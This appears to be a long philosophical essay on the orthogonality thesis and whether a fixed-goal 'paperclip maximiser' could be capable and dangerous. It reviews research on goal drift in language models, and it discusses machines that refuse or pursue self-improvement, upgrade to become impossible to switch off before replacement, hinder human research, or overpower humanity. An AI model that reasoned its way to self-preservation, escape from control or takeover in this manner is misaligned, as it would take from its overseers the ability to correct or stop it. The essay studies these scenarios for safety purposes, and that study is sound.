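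Häggström makes a similar mistake in the other direction. He suggests viewing all intelligence as instrumental because he can hardly think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. But almost any household object can serve as a weapon, and we don't conclude that all household objects are weapons. Likewise, a person can use moral insight to win an argument or sell a book, but this doesn't show that moral insight is only skill at reaching given goals.

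*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and uses "wisdom" for judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. This distinction is clear, and Müller and Cannon could adopt it without giving up anything important. But *Architectural Wisdom* also defends it on the grounds that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. Someone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom will accept that conditional and reject the thesis.

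Armstrong shows how much wording can influence us. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He takes this as a reason to doubt the first claim. But his second wording influences us too, because "algorithm" and "task" make us think of a chess program, which nobody expects to reflect on anything.

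We can avoid the dispute by stating the argument for existential risk without the word:

1. Engineers could build a system with enough optimisation power to escape human control.
2. A system with that much optimisation power could have a final goal whose pursuit would kill us.
3. Therefore, such a system could escape our control and kill us.

Both premises are now about the same property, so the argument no longer equivocates. Müller and Cannon can still reject the second premise if they think so much power requires a kind of reflection that would change the goal, but they would then need evidence about machines.

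The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim that such a system is possible. To show a serious risk, a defender needs to show that one is reasonably likely. Müller suggested in the LessWrong discussion that a valid argument might rely on a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence. His opponents would then have to estimate which goals engineers are likely to give their machines, by design or by accident.

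## Whether one fixed goal limits what a system can do

Müller and Cannon suspected that a machine general enough to threaten humanity would be too general to keep a goal it never questioned. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar view from the limits of computation, arguing that a machine whose intelligence was separate from its values could not tell which of its countless possible actions were worth considering. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser would be bad at making paperclips.

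### The frame problem

To act sensibly, an agent has to ignore nearly everything. A woman boiling an egg doesn't ask whether the price of tin affects it, and if she checked every such possibility, she would never finish. In AI research, the frame problem is the difficulty of knowing what to ignore.

Heylighen uses two calculations to show how large the problem is. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, forms. No computer could score them all by how well they served a goal.

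Heylighen thinks animals avoid the problem because their values filter what they notice. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the animal doesn't need to work out what would happen if it swallowed. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the animal. Each one responds to its own part of the situation, and nothing combines their responses into a single utility.

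Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing which words plausibly come next, and that writing reflects its writers' values as well as their knowledge. A model can therefore narrow its options to a few sensible continuations. If a company made it evaluate everything by one utility function, Heylighen expects that it would lose this filter and have to choose among all 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities again. He also expects it to become less creative, because it would discard ideas that didn't directly contribute to its goal.

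The calculations show that no system can search all the possibilities, including one with many values. A system with one final goal would be at a special disadvantage only if it couldn't learn shortcuts, and Heylighen's own example of chess suggests that it can.

AlphaZero learned chess from a single objective, the result of the game. It started with the rules and played against itself, and its neural network learned to suggest a few promising moves in each position and to estimate how the game would end. It learned which moves to ignore, and it won a match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 60 million.

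The same kind of shortcut works for the 500-word answer. A program that scores all 10,000 words each time it chooses the next word makes 500 × 10,000 = 5 million judgements instead of 10²⁰⁰⁰. This saving requires being able to judge one step at a time, which doesn't take several final goals.

Heylighen is right that such a program needs some way to tell whether a step leads in the right direction. AlphaZero does this by estimating the game's result, and it rates a strong position highly only because that position tends to lead to a win. So a capable agent may need thousands of local values, but they can all be instrumental to one final goal.

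His account of evolution partly supports this reply, since he describes the vicarious selectors as stand-ins for fitness. But a process that selects for one thing can produce creatures that want many others, as the contraception example showed. If machine learning usually works the same way, engineers who try to build a single-goal optimiser may rarely get one. Their failures would be evidence about what training tends to produce, not about how capable a single-goal system could be.

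### From chess to the world

Chess is much easier than running a factory because AlphaZero had the exact rules, could play millions of practice games and always got a clear result at the end. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years can't repeat those years to learn which first steps work best. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving, but he expects diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and the weather.

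However, these limits don't depend on the machine's goal. If nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, a machine that has reflected deeply on its values can't either.

A single-goal system could also narrow its options with a filter learned from something other than its goal. Suppose a language model suggests a hundred plans for expanding a paperclip factory, and a second program chooses the one it expects to yield the most paperclips. The model has already excluded the absurd plans, so the second program has only a hundred to compare. The combined system uses what people know about which plans are relevant, without sharing their reasons for caring.

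The second program could only choose from the language model's suggestions, though, so if the model never proposed melting down the town's bridges for steel, the program couldn't choose that plan. Heylighen similarly says that a language model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. This may be true of a model that only imitates ordinary writing. But models can also learn from results, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself instead of imitating people. Training a language model on the results of its plans changes what it proposes.

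Heylighen's other example is a maximiser that tries to remove everything that could get in its way. It would have to list endless obstacles, such as hurricanes, termites, rust and nesting birds, and consider how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust. He concludes that no agent could ever finish this task.

No agent needs to finish listing everything that could obstruct its goal. A competent factory manager repairs what breaks, keeps spare parts and buys insurance without trying to predict every misfortune. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, because its goal is to make more paperclips and it has no use for a complete list of obstacles. It would stop planning when it expected further planning to result in fewer paperclips.

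### Giving up an objective in order to reach it

Experiments with simulated robots provide better evidence that aiming at a goal can be a handicap. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tried to evolve a small neural network that could steer a robot through a maze. They bred new networks from the more successful ones and compared two definitions of success.

Under the first, a robot did well if it finished close to the exit. Under the second, which they called novelty search, it did well if it finished somewhere few earlier robots had reached, regardless of where the exit was.

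The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit favoured those that drove into a dead end and stayed there. Only 3 of 40 runs using this method produced a robot that solved the maze, compared with 39 of 40 for novelty search. Choosing the parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40, so selecting for closeness did no better than random selection.

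This shows that rewarding each small step towards a goal can be a bad way to reach it. But Lehman and Stanley still wanted a robot that could solve the maze, and they counted a run as a success when it produced one. A paperclip maximiser that needed such a robot could read their results and choose novelty search because it worked in 97.5% of runs, compared with 7.5% when progress towards the exit was rewarded. The search wouldn't reward getting closer to the exit, but the maximiser would still use its final goal to decide how to search and when to stop.

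Novelty search also depends on what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which suits a maze. If they had compared exact patterns of wheel movement, robots could have kept producing new patterns in the same corner. Novelty search also lost nearly all its advantage when they opened the maze and let robots wander outside, because there were endless new places to reach that didn't help robots solve the maze.

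Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human invention in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed them weren't trying to build a computer. An inventor in 1850 who wanted a computer and funded only research that seemed to lead to one would probably have neglected electrical research that turned out to be essential.

This problem is harder for a fixed-goal optimiser than the maze. The optimiser can't calculate the value of a discovery whose use nobody can foresee, but it can notice that research driven by curiosity has often proved useful and set aside some of its resources for it, as companies with quite narrow aims sometimes do. It would still face the difficulty Hughes and colleagues describe, that nobody yet knows how to direct open-ended invention without reducing it. If the maximiser judged its researchers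 too often by how many paperclips their work produced, it might get fewer paperclips, but a good planner could learn this and judge them less often.

### Whether reward is enough

The opposite view is that a single objective can produce every ability we associate with intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and three colleagues proposed this in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesised that we can understand intelligence and these abilities as ways for an agent to maximise reward in its environment.

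"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is food. To get as much food as possible, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried the nuts and deal with other squirrels that might steal them. It doesn't need a separate objective for memory or social understanding. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which also needs many abilities because a kitchen contains many things and people keep using it.

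If they are right, we can infer little from how simple a goal is about the abilities needed to achieve it. Making paperclips in a single room might take very few abilities, while making as many as possible in a world full of people and competitors might take almost all of them.

The squirrel example is limited because real squirrels don't have a single reward. They also avoid pain, mate and look after their young. The example shows how one objective could require many abilities, but not that a learner could acquire them all from that objective in a reasonable time. Silver and his colleagues accept that they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. Evolution took billions of years to produce squirrels, so a single reward may be enough in principle but of little use to an engineer.

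Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), where they argue that both animals and machines often need to keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into a single number, or scalar. Suppose a delivery robot learns only from a combined score for speed and safety. If its owner later decides that safety matters twice as much, the robot may have to relearn which routes are best. A robot that had recorded speed and safety separately could apply the new weights at once.

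This is an advantage for a machine that serves people whose priorities change. A paperclip maximiser's final priorities never change, but its instrumental ones do, so it should also keep separate records of time, energy and steel. Vamplew and colleagues' other main argument is that maximising a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Those risks are a reason not to build such a machine, but they aren't evidence that it would be incompetent.

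### Whether language models hold on to a goal

If rigid goals made systems less capable, we might expect more capable language models to hold their goals less firmly. Several teams have measured how consistently models pursue goals, though none of those goals was final in the sense used here.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models manage investments for an imaginary firm. They instructed each model to pursue one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the stocks that served one goal didn't serve the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, each model received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. A model told to minimise emissions might, for example, receive an email saying that pensioners depended on the fund's profits.

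They measured "goal drift" as the drop in the share of its budget that a model put into the right stocks, compared with an undisturbed run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024 and ran each test with 20 random seeds.

Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most under the plain profit instruction. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

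This may not be evidence that capable models are only weakly committed to their goals. Their training may have given them a preference for lower emissions, and the emails may have given them an excuse to act on it. A model that abandoned its instructions for this reason would be sticking to a deeper goal. Arike and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models drifted more from the profit goal because of preferences like this or because of differences between the two sets of messages.

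In a second test, the models had to pursue profit for a while so that they could later reduce emissions, then recognise when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its purchases back to low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). In the hardest conditions, it was slightly less reliable at selling the stocks it already held.

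Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the period of profit-seeking with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. The models seemed to copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

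Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using 10 seeds and a more explicit instruction. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to pursue the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the investment tests.

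Another of their tests shows how hard it is to interpret drift. They let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed its original instruction to tell it to reduce emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. They disobeyed their instructions, but they also held on to their earlier goal more firmly than the models that switched. A fixed-goal optimiser whose goal was profit would do badly on this test however good it was at investing.

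### Consistent choices and erratic mistakes

Another way to look for goals is to test whether a model's choices are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. No utility function can account for a model preferring a kayak to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a kayak.

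They found that larger and more capable models gave more consistent answers, and that the largest ones produced such circles less than 1% of the time. We would expect the opposite if greater intelligence made preferences less orderly. But consistent choices don't require a goal. A simple program that always chose the alphabetically first option would never go round in a circle, though it wouldn't do anything to bring that option about. Forcing a model to choose also makes it rank outcomes that it might otherwise treat as equal.

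Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. They asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as they might if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

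Suppose three machines each have a target of 100 paperclips a day, and error-incoherence is the share of their mean squared error that comes from variance. The first machine always makes 103, so its bias is 3 and its error is 9, all from bias. Its error-incoherence is 0. The second makes 97 and 103 on alternate days. Its average is 100, so its error of 9 comes entirely from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The third alternates between 101 and 105. Its bias² is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, about 0.31.

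Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models of different sizes. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, but that didn't fully explain the result. Among attempts at the same question, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

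On easy questions, erratic mistakes made up a smaller share of errors for the larger Qwen3 models than for the smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they tended to make up a larger share, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Erratic error can make up a larger share of a model's total error without the model becoming more erratic overall. If a small model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, half its error comes from variance. If a larger model has a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5, three quarters of its error comes from variance, even though both figures are lower. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers and giving models more room to reason each reduced error-incoherence, so some of the erratic behaviour can be fixed.

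Researchers also measure bias against the answer they wanted. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased by this measure, but it may just have learned the wrong date. A machine with a secret goal might also vary its behaviour deliberately, as a poker player does when she bluffs at random. It would then look incoherent on this measure even though everything it did served one aim.

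None of these measures reveals a final goal directly. Drift scores show how closely a model follows its instructions, the choices show how consistently it ranks outcomes, and error-incoherence shows how much its mistakes vary. The experiments also don't compare two systems that differ only in whether they can replace their final goal through reflection, and researchers would need that comparison to find out whether a fixed goal makes a system less capable. But the experiments make it hard to argue that pursuing an assigned goal steadily is a sign of low ability, because in Arike and colleagues' second test the model that kept to its goal best was also one of the most capable.

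### Why a paperclip maximiser might refuse to improve itself

A fixed goal could also limit a system's capability by discouraging it from improving itself. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its final goal, and an improved version of the agent might not share that goal. Most people who worry about superintelligence assume instead that a machine able to improve itself would do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

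In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) starts with a model economy in which anyone can take the resources of anyone weaker. If a paperclip AI can increase its own power, and each increase brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will keep going until it has taken everything.

Gans then makes two assumptions that change the result. The first is that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. The second is that gaining more power requires an AI specialised in accumulating it. Such an AI would have different interests from the paperclip AI, would want its resources and would be strong enough to take them. The paperclip AI would then face the same control problem as the humans who switched it on.

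Suppose the paperclip AI has enough steel to make a million paperclips. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, it will lose the steel and make none. If it switches on a research AI, it might use a tenth of the steel for research that doubles the yield from the rest, and make 1.8 million. So it switches on only the research AI. The research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, because it would lose its resources too.

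Gans argues that the paperclip AI could not avoid the problem by designing the power-seeking AI to hand over whatever it collects, because the new AI could never be certain it had collected enough. It would therefore keep accumulating power and resist being switched off, just as Bostrom's AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking its count.

The argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Research can make an AI powerful even if nobody designed it to seek power, since a better way to process metal might also be a better way to make weapons. Gans says the danger would return if an AI could improve itself directly and commit its later self to its original goal, but he doesn't try to settle whether this is possible.

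In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) drops Gans's assumptions and argues that even an AI that improves itself directly has reason to hesitate, mainly because it may not have the goal its designers used to train it.

He imagines engineers who reward a machine for making paperclips. During training it makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value bending for its own sake. The machine then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. It makes more paperclips, so it is better by the engineers' measure, but the first machine values bending and has created a powerful rival for its metal.

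Exact copies might not help either. If a machine's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, a copy's goal will be to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a machine only for what it does itself.

His prediction depends on the order in which machines acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising that an improved version could threaten their goals, and preventing that threat. He thinks recognition is easiest, because most people can understand the danger, while few can build better AI and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He therefore expects machines of roughly human ability to stop improving themselves until they can align the improved version. Progress would then level off for a time, at least if the machines get to decide.

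In three of the six possible orders, a machine learns how to align its successors before it recognises the danger, so there is no pause. Salib argues that if any of these orders were likely, alignment would have to be easy, and people could probably solve it too.

But aligning a successor with a machine's goal may be much easier than aligning it with human goals. The goal "as many paperclips as possible" is easier to state and check than everything people care about. A machine could therefore solve its own alignment problem long before we solved ours, and then improve without pause.

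Salib's prediction also applies only to machines that choose whether to improve themselves. He excludes systems that people use as tools to build better AI, because a tool with no awareness of its goals has no reason to protect them. A company could keep using such systems to develop more capable ones, whatever an independent agent would decide.

### An agent that can copy its goal

The argument that a machine would refuse to improve itself is weakest for the kind of machine in the original paperclip story. Yudkowsky's maximiser values every paperclip, whoever makes it, so a stronger successor would not threaten its goal if it can pass that goal on reliably. Salib accepts that two machines with this goal would have perfectly matching interests, and that a machine able to align its successors would have no reason to stop improving.

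A machine can also improve in ways that are unlikely to affect its goal, such as buying more memory, running on faster processors or learning more chemistry. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed might change what a mind cares about, since a much faster mind would solve problems differently and find slow objects frustrating. But most of these changes are to instrumental goals. A paperclip maximiser that ran a thousand times faster might stop waiting for deliveries and build its own steelworks, but it would still be doing so to make paperclips.

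So the machines with the most reason to hesitate are those whose goals are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody, including the machines themselves, can interpret. Today's neural networks are like this, and they are also the machines that least resemble the standard optimiser with one clear, fixed goal.

Even a machine that couldn't copy its goal reliably might decide to take the risk. Suppose an upgrade would multiply its output by *k* if its goal survived, and would lead to no paperclips otherwise. If *r* is the chance that the goal survives, a machine that maximises expected paperclips will upgrade whenever *r* × *k* is more than 1:

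| Effect of the upgrade on output | Chance of keeping the goal that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% more | More than about 95% |
| Twice as much | More than 50% |
| Ten times as much | More than 10% |
| A thousand times as much | More than 0.1% |

The machine would accept an even lower chance of keeping its goal through an upgrade if it expected people to replace it. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once better ones are available, and gives this as a reason for machines to hinder human research. It could equally be a reason for them to upgrade before they are replaced. If the machine has only a 50% chance of staying in use as it is, and an upgrade would make it ten times as productive and impossible to switch off, a 5% chance of keeping its goal is enough to justify upgrading.

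A maximiser could lose its goal through a series of reasonable gambles. If each of ten upgrades multiplies paperclip output by ten and has a 90% chance of preserving the goal, the maximiser should accept every one. But the chance that the goal survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The most likely result is a far more capable machine that no longer has the goal of making paperclips, though it never decided to abandon that goal. A more cautious maximiser, one that prefers a certain million paperclips to a gamble on more, might stop upgrading much earlier and remain less capable.

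## How dangerous a fixed-goal optimiser is, whatever it is called

A paperclip maximiser needs more than a lasting goal to cover the earth with factories. It must meet five conditions at the same time:

- Broad competence: it can mine, build, do science and deal with people.
- An advantage over human opposition: it gets its way even when people try to stop it.
- A goal with no point of satisfaction: more paperclips are always better, however many there are already.
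- No weight on human interests: nothing in the goal favours leaving people what they need to live.
- A goal that lasts long enough: the machine still has it when it does the damage.

A machine can do serious harm without meeting all five. A program that runs a national power grid, with the sole goal of keeping the voltage steady, might cut off hospitals during a heatwave, even though it has information only about electricity. But engineers could override it, and it would have no use for resources elsewhere in the world.

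### An advantage over humanity

Being cleverer than any human may not be enough to overpower humanity. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human power comes mostly from what people share. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from overseas. Bob benefits from knowledge and tools that millions of others built, and from banks and messaging systems that help strangers cooperate.

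Inventions show the same thing. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. People will also have AI tools, which further reduces any advantage the machine has.

This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman machine could take over quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt that a hundred thousand copies of it could. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would also have little reason to conflict, since each would value every paperclip equally, whoever made it.

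One critic of the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggests that people and machines might have conflicting goals without destroying one another, as countries often do. The philosophers reply that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other. People could not deter a vastly more powerful machine.

Other machines might be able to. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of sharing our goals. If there is only one, we have a 20% chance of a good future and an 80% chance of losing everything. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the friendly ones might secure about a fifth of the world's resources for us, which most people would prefer to the gamble. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar model and warn that having many AIs becomes less favourable if they fight or if the friendly ones are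 weaker.

So this condition depends on a machine's surroundings as well as its abilities. The same machine might be able to overpower everyone if it appeared today, but no one if it appeared after other machines had matched its abilities.

### How much a goal must leave out, and how far ahead it must look

A little concern for people may not be enough to protect them from an AI whose goal can never be fully met. Cappelen and colleagues allow that a power-seeking AI might still give some weight to the welfare of others, as countries do. Suppose a paperclip maximiser values each human life as much as a million paperclips. If a paperclip weighs one gram, a million weigh a tonne, so the machine would kill someone whenever this freed more than a tonne of steel. The earth contains over 200 billion tonnes of iron for every person alive. We would be safe only if the machine valued us enormously more,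 or followed a rule against killing that no number of paperclips could outweigh.

Grace doubts that a machine trained on human examples would get our values so badly wrong. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face looks wrong without a nose. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, and a machine that learned our values from examples might make similarly small mistakes.

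The comparison fits a program that produces typical faces, but an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. If we searched all possible images for the one a face detector rated most face-like, the result might not look like a face to us. Small errors in a machine's values could therefore be harmless while it behaved much as people do, but disastrous once it searched for extremes.

The goal also has to concern the distant future. As Grace points out, a player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Suppose a machine can make a million paperclips a year in its own factory. It could instead spend five years taking over the steel industry, making no paperclips, and then make 10 million a year. The takeover yields more paperclips only after about five and a half years, so a machine that cares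 only about the next five years will stay in its factory.

A machine that looks this far ahead must still keep its goal for the five years the takeover lasts. If the goal has a 5% chance of changing each year, the chance that it stays the same for all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The goal doesn't have to last forever for the machine to be dangerous, because a change after the takeover would come too late for anyone the machine had already killed.

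### Which conditions the definitions guarantee

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains. A machine that meets this definition must be broadly competent, but it is guaranteed an advantage over human opposition only if "human performance" includes what people can do together. Genewein and colleagues' definition comes closer to guaranteeing this advantage, because it requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. A high score for optimisation power shows that a machine has the advantage only if the score was based on a ranking of states of the whole world and people were trying to prevent the result. A Go program, for example, can score highly on a ranking of Go positions without having any advantage over people outside the game.

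Defining superintelligence by the ability to revise goals guarantees very little by itself, since people of ordinary ability can revise theirs. Writers who favour such a definition normally also require great competence. Requiring goal revision as well as competence makes it less certain that a bad goal will last, but it doesn't determine what will replace that goal.

Morari's definition goes further by requiring an intelligent agent to act on what it knows to be right. This excludes a machine that ignores human interests, if doing right includes leaving us alive.

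A machine could meet any of these definitions and still have a goal that can be fully satisfied, so we can't infer from the word "superintelligent" that it would cover the earth with factories.

### Very good at steering the world

The argument for existential risk still works if we replace "superintelligent" with "very good at steering the world". The first premise becomes that engineers could build a system that achieves its goals even when people oppose it. The second is that this system could have a goal that can never be fully satisfied, gives no weight to human interests and lasts long enough. The argument also assumes that the system would find a use for the things people need. Cappelen and colleagues say that researchers are still investigating how strong the case for instrumental convergence is, and that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we assume total ignorance about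 a machine's goals. The argument here needs a weaker assumption, because it concerns only goals that more matter and energy would always serve.

Müller and Cannon come close to accepting a weaker version of this claim. They conclude that the main issue we actually face is highly capable instrumental AI, which could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly. They think this might be a catastrophic risk, a category that includes very large and lasting damage short of extinction, but they would not call such a machine a general superintelligence.

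This leaves a disagreement about how much damage a machine could do without being able to question its goals. Müller and Cannon suggest that there may be a continuum of intelligence, from strictly instrumental, through kinds that allow some widening of the problem, to kinds that allow unlimited reflection on goals. If so, a machine might be able to kill millions before it was reflective enough to reconsider its goals. They give no reason to think that such a machine could kill millions but not everyone.

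Someone could accept all this and still doubt that engineers could build such a powerful machine. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also thinks we should replace vague talk of superintelligence, in his case with specific tasks such as prediction. He then asks how easily a machine could improve at them. He starts from Bostrom's simple model:

rate of growth in intelligence = effort put into improvement ÷ resistance to improvement

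Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1 and its yearly effort is always a tenth of its current intelligence. If the resistance stays at 1, growth is exponential, and after 50 years the machine's intelligence is about 148. If the resistance rises in step with intelligence, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows by only 0.1 a year and reaches 6 after 50 years. Benthall thinks the risk of catastrophe would be much lower in the second case.

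He also gives a reason to expect high resistance. A machine that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence can become more accurate only until it does this perfectly, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It can intelligently improve the beliefs it starts with only by learning from data. So it soon needs better hardware and better data, and it can't get either just by rewriting its own code.

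This is a sound objection to the idea of a machine that becomes all-powerful by thinking in isolation, but the maximiser in the story buys computers, runs experiments and watches people. Benthall also doesn't show how far above human ability a machine could get before it reached his limits. Since the model has no unit of intelligence, we can't tell whether a score of 6 would be enough to overpower us. Benthall accepts that his argument isn't decisive. A machine could also have an advantage without improving itself, because engineers might build it with one.

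### Four systems compared

Apart from the Go program, the systems below are imaginary. The last one wants 1,000 paperclips by Friday, and cares about nothing else.

| Condition | Go program | Paperclip maximiser | Equally capable agent that revises its goals | Broadly competent agent with a modest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage over human opposition | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
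| No point of satisfaction | No, each game ends | Yes | Depends on its current goal | No, 1,000 is enough |
| No weight on human interests | Yes | Yes | Depends on its current goal | Yes |
| Goal lasts long enough | Yes | Yes | Depends on when it changes | Yes, but only Friday matters |
| Likely result | Harmless | Catastrophe | Could be either | Usually harmless |

The Go program's goal is as fixed as the paperclip maximiser's and gives no more weight to people's welfare, but the program is harmless because it can only play Go.

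The agent with the modest goal is usually harmless because it can order the paperclips from a shop. But suppose an order has a 99.9% chance of arriving by Friday, and hijacking the delivery company's vans would raise this to 99.99%. An agent that cares only about the chance of success will hijack the vans, even though its goal is easy to satisfy.

The designers could easily prevent this by telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success, or by giving some weight to the people in the vans. Hijacking the vans raises the chance of success by only 0.0009, so if success is worth 1 to the agent, it will leave them alone as long as hijacking counts as a loss of 0.001. A weight that small would make no difference to a paperclip maximiser that could gain billions of tonnes of steel.

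*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* recommends something similar for machines that follow instructions. It argues that their long-term aims matter less for safety than whether they are motivated to reject rogue behaviour. An agent with this motivation would refuse the hijacking because of what it involves, without having to calculate how many paperclips it was worth.

### When revising a goal makes a machine safer

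An agent that can revise its goals might start out wanting paperclips and come to care about people before it has hurt anyone, but it might also start out caring about people and stop. As a possible example, Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments, for instance from an evolutionary point of view, that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to this conclusion. They don't endorse the view, and they add that such an extinction might not involve harming anyone. But the machine in their example reaches its conclusion by reflecting on ethics, the ability that was supposed to make it safer than a paperclip maximiser.

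Whether revision makes a machine safer on balance depends on how good its first goal was. Suppose reflection turns a dangerous goal into a safe one half the time, and a safe goal into a dangerous one a fifth of the time:

| Chance that the first goal is dangerous | Chance of ending with a dangerous goal if it never changes | Chance of ending with a dangerous goal after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 21.5% |
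| 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

Careless engineers would be better off with a machine that revises its goals, and careful ones with a machine that doesn't. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who trust reflection would expect it to turn a safe goal into a dangerous one much less often. But if there is any chance of this, a sufficiently reliable engineer would add risk by letting the machine revise its goals.

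The ability to revise goals won't protect anyone if the machine can take over in one year but needs ten years of reflection to find a better goal.

### Too foolish to be dangerous

Some critics think that the paperclip maximiser's rigidity would make it easy to defeat. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses a machine that is meant to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this. Loosemore thinks it is incoherent to suppose that a machine could be this foolish and also too intelligent for anyone to stop.

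He credits Hibbard with an earlier version of the objection. Yudkowsky had described a machine that learns to recognise smiling human faces and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky answered that people who argue this way imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and can decide to do something more sensible. But the code determines what the machine chooses. The machine could tell drawings from people perfectly well and still count both towards its score.

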